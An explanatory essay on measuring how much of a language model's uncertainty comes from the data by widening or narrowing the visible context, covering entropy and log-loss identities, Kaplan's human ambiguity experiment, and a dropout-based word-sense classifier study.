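# Withholding context to measure how much of a language model's uncertainty comes from the data

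## What withholding context is meant to measure

A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to each word that might come next, or to each possible answer to a question. The probabilities add up to one. Sometimes nearly all the probability goes to one answer, and sometimes it is spread over many. Two different causes can produce the same spread. The text may leave the answer open, so that no reader could do better, or it may settle the answer when the model hasn't learned enough to identify it.

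One way to tell the causes apart is to vary how much text the model sees. In a context sweep, an experimenter gives the model the same item several times with different amounts of surrounding text and compares the outputs. The visible text is called the window. The target is the word, sense or answer the model must predict, and it stays the same.

A model might be asked to predict the sense of "bank" in the sentence "After the flood, two surveyors measured the steep bank below the mill". With no neighbouring words, a good predictor should assign probabilities according to how often people use each sense, which in most prose means a high probability for the financial sense and a low one for the riverside. Adding the neighbouring word "steep" should shift probability towards the riverside, though how far depends on how often writers use "steep" with each sense, since bank charges can be steep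 too. With the whole sentence visible, almost all the probability should be on the riverside. A predictor that put all the probability there after seeing only "bank" would be right in this case but wrong for nearly every other use of the word. If a predictor stayed evenly split after seeing the whole sentence, its uncertainty would have some cause other than ambiguity.

### The quantities

Let X be the visible text and Y the target. The true probability p(y|x) is the share of cases with target y among all cases where the visible text is exactly x. The model's probability for y given x is q(y|x).

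Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

H(q) = −Σ q(y) log₂ q(y)

Entropy is measured in bits, or in nats if the logarithm is natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero when one answer has all the probability. With two answers, its maximum is 1 bit, at an even split. Confidence is a cruder summary, a single number for how sure the model is of one answer. Experimenters take it from the largest probability, from how often repeated samples agree, or from a figure the model outputs when prompted for its confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest version for a classifier, an uncertainty score equal to one minus the largest probability.

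Unlike those two numbers, log loss depends on what the right answer was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually occurred, averaged over cases. A model that gave 0.9 to the correct sense has a loss of 0.15 bits for that case, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 3.32 bits.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right, so about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability should be correct. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that even a model that ignores all context and always gives each word its overall frequency in the language is perfectly calibrated. But such a model would be useless, and its curve in a context sweep would be flat.

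Data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the uncertainty an ideal predictor would still have given the visible text. Its size is the entropy of p. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from the model's limited knowledge or training, and a better model would not have it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who does not know whether "kichwa" means head or tail may give each answer a probability of one half, as they would for the coin toss. A dictionary would remove their uncertainty about the word but not about the toss.

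Kang and colleagues list several sources of model uncertainty: scarce or biased training data, an unsuitable architecture, and a mismatch between the training data and the data the model sees in use. This mismatch is a problem for methods that delete words, because a sentence missing most of its words is unusual input for a model.

Ambiguity is narrower than data uncertainty. A text is ambiguous when it supports more than one reading or answer for a competent reader. "My phone number is" has one plain meaning, but it doesn't determine the next digit.

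### Two identities

Write X_k for the text visible at window k and L_k for the model's average log loss there. Then

L_k = H(Y|X_k) + D_k

where H(Y|X_k) is the true conditional entropy, the data uncertainty averaged over all the texts that can appear in the window, and D_k is the average divergence of the model from the truth. The derivation takes one line. For any single case,

−log q(y|x) = −log p(y|x) + log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

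When we average over the true distribution p, the first term on the right becomes the conditional entropy. The second becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to the model's distribution q, which is never negative and is zero only where q equals p. The text therefore sets a minimum for the average log loss, and any mismatch between q and p adds to it. Kang and colleagues split other ways of scoring errors similarly, into the risk of the best possible predictor and an excess risk.

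An experimenter can measure only the sum of the floor and the penalty, because nobody knows p for natural text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues needed the floor for their analysis, so they used 0.317 nats per byte of text and repeated the fits with values from 0.260 to 0.334. This range is wide enough to matter when the penalty is small.

The second identity concerns the text that the experimenter hides. Call it C. Its value for predicting the target, given what is already visible, is

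I(Y;C|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C)

The value of the hidden context is the data uncertainty without it minus the average data uncertainty with it. This difference is the conditional mutual information, which is never negative. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a version of it by generating possible clarifications of a question and using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones.

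Put the two together and compare a narrow window k with a wider window m that also contains C:

L_k − L_m = I(Y;C|X_k) + (D_k − D_m)

A context sweep is meant to measure the first term on the right. The second term is the change in the model's own error, which can have either sign. The fall in log loss overstates the value of the hidden text if the model handles fragments poorly, which makes D_k large, and understates it if the model handles long passages poorly, which makes D_m large.

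Replacing log loss with predictive entropy requires one more assumption. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the two have the same average when the model is fully calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives to all answers, not only the top one, match how often those answers occur. Even then, the average entropy equals data uncertainty plus any information in the text that the model fails to use. When they recalibrated the probabilities of 45 openly available checkpoints (saved versions of a model), log loss improved by less than 0.34%. This suggests that the assumption is reasonable for next-word prediction on ordinary text, but it is much weaker evidence for fragments, which they did not test.

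There are formulas for computing both kinds of uncertainty from the model's outputs without hiding any text. However, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite a comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Estimates that agree so closely are probably measuring the same thing. Hiding text at least lets an experimenter change data uncertainty on purpose and check whether a measurement responds.

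### The example in numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that "bank" means a financial institution with probability 0.9 and a riverbank with probability 0.1. An ideal predictor that sees only the word has an entropy of 0.469 bits over the two meanings. Now suppose it can also see whether "steep" is next to the word. "Steep" appears there with probability 0.45 when "bank" means a riverbank and 0.05 when it means a financial institution.

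"Steep" then appears in 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.09 of all cases. Half of these cases are about rivers and half are about finance, so a predictor that uses this cue should give each topic a probability of 0.5.

| What the predictor sees | Share of cases | Financial | Riverbank | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.469 |
| "steep" is there | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
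| "steep" is not there | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.329 |
| Average after checking | 1.00 | | | 0.390 |

Checking for the cue lowers entropy on average, from 0.469 to about 0.39 bits, and the difference of 0.08 bits is I(Y;C|X). In the 9% of cases where "steep" appears, entropy more than doubles. This increase is correct, because the predictor initially gave finance a high probability and the cue is good evidence against it.

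The theorem is about the average over all the values that Y might take, but textbook statements can hide this. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, summarizes the theorem as "knowing Y can never make you more uncertain about X, only less". Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) recounts how the statistician Dennis Lindley distinguished single results from the average when he worked out how much information an experiment provides. He defined the information from one observed result as the entropy before minus the entropy after. This can be negative for a single result, but not for the average over possible results, which is what a planner wants before running the experiment.

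The choice of test items therefore matters a lot. If the test set included only sentences containing "steep bank", the entropy of an ideal predictor would rise from 0.469 to 1 bit on every item. The average in the theorem covers cases in their natural proportions, which a test set built around rare senses or tricky cues does not preserve.

Accuracy can stay the same even when a cue carries information. The best guess from "bank" alone is "financial", which is right 90% of the time. After the check for "steep", "financial" is still the best guess when the word is absent and no worse than the alternative when it is present, so the best attainable accuracy stays at 90%. The average of the largest probability also stays at 0.9. A sweep that recorded only accuracy or confidence would therefore show no effect from the cue.

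Suppose that, unlike the ideal predictor, a model overreacts to "steep" and gives the riverbank a probability of 0.95 whenever the word appears, but gets everything else right. With the added context, its average predictive entropy falls from 0.469 to 0.325 bits, further than the ideal predictor's, but its average log loss rises from 0.469 to 0.497 bits. The cue still provides 0.08 bits of information, but the model's divergence from the true probabilities grows from zero to 0.108 bits. Someone who plotted only entropy would see it fall and wrongly conclude that the context had helped.

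So the curve is guaranteed to fall only on average, and only for an ideal predictor. It can rise on a single item without anything being wrong, and a real model's entropy can fall even if the ambiguity remains.

### Irreducible, given what is visible

Data uncertainty is irreducible only for a predictor limited to a given context. In the example, an ideal predictor that sees only "bank" has 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and no amount of training will lower that figure. An experimenter who has the full sentence can remove the uncertainty by showing the predictor the rest of it. The usual shorthand, which calls data uncertainty irreducible and model uncertainty reducible, leaves out this dependence on context.

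Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), writing about the reliability of engineered structures in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, make the label depend on the modeller. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make a similar point about machine learning with an example in which two classes of points overlap along one measured feature. No classifier can do well in the overlap, but adding a second feature separates the classes. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty are relative to a setting, which comprises the possible inputs and outputs, the models under consideration and the probabilities that link inputs to outputs.

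Kirchhof and colleagues apply the argument to a chatbot that can ask questions. The user's question stays fixed, and x_t is the conversation up to time t. Someone who looks only at x_t can call the remaining uncertainty aleatoric, because the conversation so far doesn't determine the answer, while someone else can call it epistemic, because a follow-up question would reduce it. Kirchhof and colleagues think neither label is wrong, and see this as a reason to give up the strict dichotomy for conversational systems. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, also find existing discussions incoherent, which they attribute to using two terms for too many distinct quantities.

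In a context sweep, an item's data uncertainty has a definite value only at a given window k, so the difficulty is mostly in recording which window each value refers to. Kirchhof and colleagues also note a practical difference between text and tables of measurements. Adding a column to a table changes the kind of input a model must accept, but a longer passage is still a string of characters. The same trained model can therefore read every window, which lets the experimenter hold the model constant while varying the text.

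### More context and more training data

A wider window and a larger training set both tend to lower log loss, but they act on different terms of the first identity. More training data of the same kind doesn't change H(Y|X_k) but should shrink D_k. Suppose a model has seen "steep bank" only a few times and assigns the riverbank a probability of 0.7. The true probability in the example is 0.5, so the model's log loss on that phrase is 1.13 bits. With thousands more examples, the loss falls towards 1 bit, but only more words from the sentence can bring it below that.

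A wider window changes H(Y|X_k) and may also change D_k. Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect more features to reduce aleatoric uncertainty but increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. For text, this would mean that an increase in the model's own error offsets part of the reduction in uncertainty from a longer window. The size of this offset has to be measured, and it may be small for a model trained on long documents.

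The division also has a weakness on the training side. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more training data can leave model uncertainty unchanged. Its simplest construction has two kinds of input. Every training example is of the first kind, and its label is a fair coin flip. Inputs of the second kind all have the same label, a hidden bit, which the learner must predict. The training examples carry no information about this bit, so the learner's uncertainty stays at 1 bit however many it sees. All of this is model uncertainty, because anyone who knew the bit would predict perfectly. A single example of the second kind would reveal it. If a small share of the training examples is of the second kind, the number of examples needed to learn the bit grows in inverse proportion to that share.

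Chopped-up text may resemble the second kind of input. A model trained on whole documents has been trained on few inputs consisting only of the words "steep bank", and training on more whole documents may not improve its predictions for them. The analogy is loose because models that predict the next word are trained on very short contexts at the start of every document, although these openings differ from fragments cut out of the middle. Still, the analogy is a reason to doubt that a large, well-trained model must have a small D_k at every window.

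A second construction from Young applies directly to added text. The target is a fair bit, an unknown rule is another fair bit, and an observation reveals only whether the two match. A coded message works this way, with the code as the rule. Before the message arrives, nobody can predict the target, even if they know the code. Afterward, anyone who knows the code can work out the target, but a model that never learned it still gives each value a probability of one half. The model's entropy is 1 bit both before and after, so the curve is flat even though all of the uncertainty has moved from the data to the model.

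### Other reasons for a falling curve

When entropy or log loss falls as the window widens, the hidden text may have resolved a real ambiguity. These are the main rivals to that explanation:

- Short fragments are unlike anything in the model's training, and the wider window merely brings the input back to a familiar form.
- Length alone has an effect. Placebo context, which lengthens the input without informing about the target, would lower the curve too.
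- The added text repeats the answer or a phrase that usually accompanies it, and the model copies without resolving anything.
- The model reacts too strongly to weak cues, so that entropy falls while log loss does not.
- The items differ between windows, for instance because only long documents can fill the widest one.

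## Human readers given one word, two words or a whole sentence

In *Translation*, a memorandum about whether computers could translate, Weaver (1949) imagined reading a book through an opaque mask with a hole one word wide. A reader who sees only the word "fast" cannot tell whether it means rapid or motionless. Weaver argued that if the hole were widened to show N words on either side, the reader could decide the meaning of the middle word once N was large enough. At the extreme, the reader would see the whole book, and a well-written book leaves no doubt about what the middle word means. Weaver wanted to know the smallest N that works in a tolerable fraction of cases.

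Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, expected N to vary by word and subject. It might be zero for "the", very low in chemistry or engineering, and higher in sociology. He also raised the possibility of looking at the nearest nouns instead of the nearest words, in which case the width of the slit would be the wrong thing to measure.

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, says the memorandum directly led to the research of Abraham Kaplan, a philosopher who studied Weaver's question with human readers.

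### Kaplan's experiment

In *An Experimental Study of Ambiguity and Context*, which the RAND Corporation first issued in November 1950, Kaplan (1955) gave seven readers 140 words to interpret. Four had considerable training in the mathematical sciences, and three had only a high school education. The words came from random sentences in ten books of pure and applied mathematics, on subjects from topology to meteorology and the design of metal structures. All were nouns, verbs or adjectives, and most were common, such as "field", "current", "bears" and "solution".

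Kaplan listed ten senses for each word. On average, 5.6 of them were dictionary senses of the word, and the rest were false ones taken from other words of the same part of speech. The list for "assume" includes the real senses "suppose", "feign, sham" and "receive, adopt", and the false sense "swallow eagerly". The readers first saw each word alone and marked every sense in which they thought people might sometimes use it. Later they saw the word again in one of seven windows cut from its original sentence, and marked the senses they found acceptable there.

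Kaplan left out unrelated words that share a spelling, such as the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that holds money. The test covered only different senses of a single word, such as "blow" meaning to pant and "blow" meaning to boast. These distinctions are finer, so context should help readers more with "bank" than it did with the words Kaplan tested.

Every reader saw all 140 words, each at only one window width, so nobody could carry an answer from the whole sentence back to a shorter fragment of it. Every word appeared at every width, so easier words cannot explain a better result in the wider windows. The drawback is that only one person read each word at each width, and the seven readings of "current" come from seven different people.

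When they saw each word alone, the readers judged 75% of the listed senses correctly, with individual scores ranging from 62% to 84%. Someone who accepted every sense on every list would have scored 56%.

Kaplan's main measure is the "reduction":

reduction = senses accepted in the window ÷ senses the same reader accepted in isolation

The name is confusing because a lower figure means the window removed more senses. If a reader accepts six senses of "field" in isolation and three in the window, the reduction is 50%.

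| What the reader saw | Mean reduction | Readings below 30% | Readings above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word before | 75% | 37% | 15% |
| One word after | 57% | 41% | 11% |
| One word on each side | 47% | 41% | 5% |
| Two words before | 50% | 38% | 6% |
| Two words after | 56% | 36% | 11% |
| Two words on each side | 44% | 51% | 10% |
| Whole sentence | 47% | 60% | 8% |

One word on each side removed about half the senses, and the whole sentence, at 15 to 40 words, did no better on average. In *Word Sense Disambiguation*, Ide and Véronis (1998) summarize this well-known result as no significant difference between two words on either side and the full sentence, and they list several later studies of Russian and French that reported the same. In one of these, Choueka and Lusignan (1985) found that a single neighbouring word was reliable in eight cases out of ten. Otherwise, Ide and Véronis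 found few systematic attempts to answer Weaver's question, and researchers kept choosing the amount of context more or less arbitrarily.

The other columns of the table make the equality look less secure. The ratio fell below 30% in 60% of readings with the whole sentence, against 51% with two words on each side. The whole sentence has no better an average, 47%, because a few of its ratios are very high. If the readings in each of Kaplan's bands lie near its middle, and the 47% is a mean of individual ratios, then the 8% of readings above 100% must average about 250%, as when a reader accepts two senses in isolation and five in the sentence. Without such readings, the means would be roughly 29% for the sentence and 33% for two words on each side. On the same assumptions, the standard error of the 47% is about five points, so the published gap of three points is no evidence in favour of either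 window.

### Words with content and words without

Kaplan found that the properties of the target word had only slight effects. The mean reduction was 54.1% for words with many senses and 53.4% for words with few. Familiar and rare words also differed by only a few points. What was in the window and who was reading it had much larger effects.

Kaplan separated windows made up entirely of function words ("the", "of", "which", "would") from windows with at least one content word.

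| What the reader saw | Function words only | At least one content word | Three least accurate readers | Three most accurate readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word before | 80% | 66% | 109% | 59% |
| One word after | 66% | 28% | 67% | 51% |
| One word on each side | 54% | 40% | 58% | 46% |
| Two words before | 61% | 43% | 57% | 48% |
| Two words after | 62% | 51% | 63% | 52% |
| Two words on each side | 45% | 44% | 60% | 36% |
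| Whole sentence | – | 47% | 76% | 26% |
| Average | 61.3% | 45.6% | 70.0% | 45.5% |

A single content word after the target left 28% of its senses possible, while two function words after it left 62%. A plot of ambiguity against the number of visible words would be misleading, because the same number of words can carry very different amounts of information. Kaplan therefore advised showing one word on each side, and going to two if either is a function word.

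However, the 28% is based on only 33 readings. The same 33 targets are also among the 78 that had a content word somewhere in the next two words, for which the figure is 51%. Either a content word helps much less from two places away, or 33 readings by a handful of people are a noisy sample. With two words on each side the effect disappears, but only 25 windows of that width had no content word, so Kaplan thought the result suspect.

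The text, rather than the experimenter, also determined which targets had a content word next to them. An adjective usually comes right before its noun, so "strong" in "strong current" has an informative neighbour that many verbs lack. Part of the difference between the two columns may therefore come from the kinds of target in each. A cleaner test would keep the target the same and replace the content word beside it with a function word.

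Function words are the closest thing to a placebo context in this experiment, but they aren't a true placebo, since "on" after "bears" gives a reader a good deal of information. Kaplan also never showed readers the bare word a second time. The question had changed from what a word might sometimes mean to what it could mean here, and a reader who simply became stricter at the second showing would have brought the figure below 100% without using the neighbouring words. So the gap between 61.3% and 45.6% is better evidence for an effect of content than the drop from 100% to 61.3% is for an effect of function words.

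Early machine translation researchers used Kaplan's result to justify looking only at immediate neighbours. Harper (1957), in *Contextual Analysis*, cites it in support of such a method for Russian scientific prose, where 43% of the running words in a sample had several possible English equivalents. But in Harper's examples, the translation depends on the type of neighbouring word. The preposition "po" becomes "along" before a noun for a path or surface and "according to" before a noun for a living being. Harper also speculated that the word "polymorphic" in a title might determine the translation of several words throughout a chemistry article, in which case the useful context would be a single word thousands of words away from the target.

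### The same window, different readers

Readers' accuracy made an even larger difference than content. For each window, Kaplan compared the three readers who had judged the relevant words best in isolation with the three who had judged them worst. Given the whole sentence, readers on average kept 47% of the senses they had accepted in isolation, but the accurate readers kept 26% and the inaccurate ones 76%.

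Accurate readers clearly did best with the whole sentence. Their figure fell from 46% with one word on each side to 36% with two and 26% with the sentence. For inaccurate readers, it rose from 58% to 60% to 76%. The overall average is flat between two words and the sentence because the fall for accurate readers offsets the rise for inaccurate ones. Later writers took this flat average to mean that two neighbours are as good as a sentence.

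The gap between the groups is just as wide with a single preceding word (109% against 59%), so weak readers losing their way in long sentences would not explain it. A likelier reason, for at least part of the gap, is that the accuracy score and the reduction both use the senses that the reader accepted in isolation. Suppose two readers accept the same two senses of the target in a sentence. If one had accepted six senses in isolation and the other only two, the first gets a reduction of 33% and the second gets 100%. Kaplan found no general tendency to overlook senses (readers accepted 5.5 per word, when 5.6 were real), but a few very small starting counts are enough to inflate an average of ratios. The number of senses that each group accepted in the sentence would show how much of the gap is real, but Kaplan gives only the ratios.

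When Kaplan kept only accurate readers and windows with a content word, the shorter windows gave reductions between 33% and 42%, with no consistent pattern by width, and the whole sentence gave 26%. Some of these figures are based on very few readings, 13 in one case. Kaplan concluded that under good conditions a short window reduces a word's possible senses from about five and a half to one and a half or two.

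Bar-Hillel also objected to Weaver that the effect of context depends on the reader. He accepted that enough text determines a word's meaning, but only for the intelligent readers the author wrote for. In his example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers immediately take "pen" to mean a playpen because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. A reader without that knowledge could see the whole paragraph and still be undecided. This would be model uncertainty, since the text leaves no real doubt.

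Bar-Hillel also claimed that no imaginable program could make the right choice, which has turned out to be wrong. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had language models choose among the dictionary senses of words in running text, and the best model agreed with the reference answer 95.6% of the time. The point about readers still holds, because the result of a context sweep always depends on both the text and the reader's ability to use it.

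### When context adds senses

About 9% of all the readings in a window had a reduction above 100%, which means the reader accepted more senses after seeing the neighbouring words than before.

In the "steep bank" example, the cue properly raised an ideal predictor's entropy, but added context cannot raise a consistent reader's count of possible senses. Readers who saw a word in isolation had to mark every sense it might sometimes have. A consistent reader would already have marked any sense that "current" can have in this sentence, so the senses accepted in a window should always be a subset of those accepted in isolation.

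So the ratios above 100% come from the reader, not from the ambiguity of the text. The neighbouring words may have reminded the reader of a forgotten sense, or the reader may have marked the two lists by different standards. Ratios below 100% can hide the same effects, since a reader who goes from six senses to three may have dropped four and remembered a new one.

### What a count of senses leaves out

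Kaplan could check the readers' answers only for words shown in isolation, where the real senses are listed in the dictionary. For words in a window, there was no correct answer. A reader who kept one sense out of six would score 17%, an excellent reduction, even if that sense was wrong. Like predictive entropy without log loss, the measure records how far the reader narrowed the possibilities but not whether the reader kept the right one. Claude Shannon avoided this problem in his guessing experiment of the same period by asking people for the next letter of a text, which the experimenter could look up.

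Supplying correct senses is difficult. Philippov and colleagues asked three professional lexicographers to judge the senses of 363 words in context. These were unusually hard cases, selected because language models' answers differed from the existing labels. The three lexicographers agreed unanimously on 124 words and by two to one on another 183. They reached no agreement on 29, and at least two of them could not give an answer for the remaining 27. Agreement rose when the researchers merged closely related senses, so at least some of the difficulty came from the dictionary's fine distinctions and not from the sentences.

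The same is probably true of the senses that Kaplan's readers kept. In "the committee assumed control of the budget", a reader could reasonably accept three senses from Kaplan's list, "undertake", "appropriate, usurp" and "receive, adopt", without any doubt about what the committee did. Kaplan would count this as threefold ambiguity.

In other cases a sentence really is too short to show which meaning a word has. One of the lexicographers' items was "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", where "study" could be the investigation or the document that describes it. The next sentence mentions "the report", which resolves the ambiguity. Such cases seem to be uncommon. When Philippov and colleagues gave two versions of Gemma, Google's open model, several surrounding sentences instead of one, accuracy rose by only 0.91 and 0.78 percentage points, though the gain could still be large on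 the few items that need more context.

Counting the remaining senses also treats them as equally likely. A reader who keeps two senses of a word might think them equally probable, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, or might be 99% sure of one of them, which is 0.08 bits. Kaplan's count is two in both cases, so it would not change if a neighbouring word made an undecided reader 99% sure. In *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord had several people rate on a graded scale how well each dictionary sense applied to a word, and kept every rating. These ratings can show that a sense fits poorly without ruling it out, but they are not probabilities. More recent studies estimate probabilities by collecting many people's answers to the same question.

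## A word-sense classifier with a widening window

Kaplan's readers could only accept or reject a sense, whereas a classifier gives every sense a probability, so an experimenter can widen the window and record how the probabilities change. Liu and Liu (2023) did this in *Ambiguity Meets Uncertainty* and used the results to test how well a classifier captures data uncertainty.

Their classifier performs word-sense disambiguation, which means choosing from a dictionary's list the sense a word has in a particular sentence. In "Book a hotel, please", "book" means to reserve, and in "Read the book, please" it means a written work. Researchers usually take the list of senses from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English, and train their systems on SemCor, a collection of texts in which people marked the WordNet senses of about 226,000 words. The standard tests also label the target word as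 a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, so a system given only "book" and the label "verb" can rule out the written work.

### Four scores from one classifier

Liu and Liu used a classifier that Conia and Navigli had released in 2021. It adapts BERT, a Google language model that processes all the words of a sentence together. The classifier was trained to identify word senses using whole SemCor sentences. Liu and Liu kept the released parameters and did not train it on shortened text.

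The simplest of their uncertainty scores is one minus the largest probability in a single run of the classifier. The other three use dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. Engineers normally use it only in training, but Liu and Liu left it on during the test and ran each item 20 times, so each run, or pass, behaved like a slightly different classifier. They did this in three rounds and averaged the results.

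In the table, p_t(s) is the probability of sense s on pass t, p̄(s) is its average over the T passes, and S is the number of senses. The last two columns show invented cases with two senses. In the steady case, every pass gives each sense a probability of 0.5. In the split case, half the passes give the first sense a probability of 0.9, and the other half give the second sense 0.9.

| Score | Formula | Steady case | Split case |
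|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability (MP) | 1 − max p(s), from one pass without dropout | – | – |
| Sampled maximum probability (SMP) | 1 − max p̄(s) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability variance (PV) | (1/S) Σ_s (1/T) Σ_t (p_t(s) − p̄(s))² | 0 | 0.16 |
| BALD | −Σ_s p̄(s) log p̄(s) + (1/T) Σ_t Σ_s p_t(s) log p_t(s) | 0 | 0.53 bits |

BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate passes. Like PV, it measures how far the passes disagree, so it estimates model uncertainty, but it misses any mistake the passes share. SMP can't distinguish a classifier that is steadily undecided from one whose passes disagree. Liu and Liu did not report the average entropy of the separate passes, which is the usual estimate of data uncertainty.

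They ranked the scores by how well each one picks out the classifier's mistakes on five standard test sets, using two measures on which lower is better. The first discards answers from most to least uncertain and adds up the errors that remain. The second is the share of reversed pairs, in which the classifier was less uncertain about the item with the larger loss. With the five sets combined, SMP had the fewest reversed pairs (9.44%), followed by MP (9.78%), BALD (11.52%) and PV (11.91%). The first measure gave the same order, but SMP barely beat MP (6.11 against 6.13), and MP did better on three of the five sets.

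Liu and Liu also plotted the scores for wrong answers only. The MP scores bunched towards low uncertainty, with a skewness of 0.93 against 0.24 for SMP, which Liu and Liu took as a sign that a single pass is overconfident when it is wrong. They describe all three dropout scores as more balanced, although BALD's skewness was 0.81. They chose SMP for the main experiments. Their ranking is a reasonable way to choose a score that predicts errors, but errors come from both kinds of uncertainty, so a good rank doesn't make SMP a measure of data uncertainty.

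### Hiding words by distance and by grammar

For the sweep, Liu and Liu used part of SemEval-2007, one of the five test sets, and shortened its sentences in two ways.

The simpler method keeps L words on each side of the target. In their example, "please book a hotel", the target is "book". The classifier sees only "book" with L = 0, "please book a" with L = 1, and the whole sentence with L = 2. They tried widths of 0, 1, 2, 8, 12, 16 and 20 words, and then the full context.

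Their other method uses grammar to choose which words to keep. A parser, a program that works out which words depend on which, turns the sentence into a graph. "Hotel" is the object of "book", so a line connects them, and another line connects "a" to "hotel". The classifier sees only the words within H steps of the target. With H = 1 it sees "please book hotel", and with H = 2 it also sees "a". They tried values of H from 0 to 5 and then the full context.

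The grammatical window can reach distant words early. In "The bank that my sister's firm sued last year has closed", one grammatical step from "bank" reaches "closed", the last word, while a window of two words on each side stops at "my". This is close to Weaver's suggestion that the nearest nouns might matter more than the nearest words. However, Liu and Liu did not compare the two methods at equal numbers of visible words, so we can't tell from their curves whether grammar selects more useful context. The parser also must read the whole sentence to choose which words to keep, so the hidden words influence which words the classifier sees.

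### The curves

As L increased, average uncertainty fell and accuracy rose. The trend was similar for H. SMP was higher than MP, especially when L or H was 0 or 1, where Liu and Liu thought the classifier should be much less certain. They concluded that it "can adequately capture data uncertainty".

The curves move in the direction one would expect if the classifier responds to ambiguity, but "adequately" is also a claim about the size of the response. One can check the size by comparing the average uncertainty score with the error rate. MP and SMP are both one minus the confidence in the leading sense, so for a well-calibrated classifier the two should be equal at every window width. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 80% as the window widens, while average uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Both curves would have the right shape, but the classifier would show only half the uncertainty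 it should at both ends. Liu and Liu plot uncertainty and accuracy together but don't discuss whether they add up to one.

The gap between SMP and MP could also reflect model uncertainty, which appears as differences between the dropout passes. SMP can't be lower than the average of the scores from the separate passes, and it is higher only when the passes differ on which sense is most likely. In the split case above, each pass has a score of 0.1 but SMP is 0.5. The large gap for very short windows could therefore mean that the passes differ more when the window contains only a word or two. The comparison isn't exact, because MP comes from a pass without dropout and dropout may itself lower confidence.

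BALD should help here, because it isolates the disagreement. An appendix plots PV and BALD for the same windows, but Liu and Liu comment only that SMP is higher than either, particularly with little context. The scores have different scales, so their relative heights mean little, and how BALD changes with the window matters more. If BALD falls as the window widens, then SMP's fall reflects a drop in disagreement as well as in data uncertainty.

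Even then, BALD could fall without the classifier having become better informed. The network computes a raw score for each sense and converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose there are two senses, and dropout moves the difference between their raw scores (the first minus the second) up or down by 1. If the difference is normally 0, the probability of the first sense moves between 27% and 73%, and BALD is 0.16 bits. If the difference is normally 3, the same change moves the probability only between 88% and 98%, and BALD is 0.03 bits. Anything that makes the classifier more confident, including a misleading cue, therefore tends to lower BALD.

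Other parts of the design limit what can be concluded from the curves. Nobody asked people to interpret the shortened sentences, so there is no record of how ambiguous each one was. Kaplan's readers ruled out about half the candidate senses with one word on each side, but Liu and Liu tried no widths between 2 and 8, where much of the change may occur. Many sentences are already complete before L reaches 20. The curves are averages over part of one small dataset, so they hide any items on which a new word ought to raise uncertainty, as "steep" does before "bank". Liu and Liu also didn't test a placebo context, such as neighbours taken from an unrelated sentence, and the classifier had learned its senses from whole sentences. Length or unfamiliar input may therefore account for part of the fall.

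The best evidence that the scores respond to ambiguity comes from full sentences. The test sets' annotators accepted more than one sense as correct for 340 items. Average SMP on these was 0.22, against 0.12 on the 6,913 items with a single correct sense. This comparison does use human judgement, but words with several acceptable senses probably also have more listed senses. Liu and Liu found that average SMP rose sharply with the number of listed senses, from 0.04 for words with one or two to 0.16 for those with three to six and 0.22 for those with more. Verbs, which tend to have many senses, averaged 0.22, against 0.13 for nouns.

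### The commonest sense as a fallback

When the rest of the sentence is hidden, the best guess is the word's most frequent sense, which WordNet generally lists first. Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022), in *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, found that the first-listed sense is correct for 65.2% of the 7,253 words in the standard test sets. Excluding the 1,301 words that have only one sense, it is correct for about 58%.

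In a test set with the same mix of senses, a classifier that always chose the first-listed sense, with calibrated probabilities, would have an average uncertainty of about 0.42. Always choosing that sense becomes a problem when the classifier can see the full sentence again. Maru and colleagues tested seven leading systems on full sentences and found that they chose the first-listed sense for between 69% and 81% of the words, more often than it was correct. On the 541 words that all seven got wrong, they chose the first-listed sense at least 62.7% of the time, though it was correct for only 2% of those words.

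One example comes from the Conia and Navigli system that Liu and Liu later used. In it, a therapist is sitting down to meet "some new therapy clients, a couple", when the building starts shaking. The system labeled "couple" as a small indefinite number. The intended sense is a pair of people who live together, and few readers would hesitate over it.

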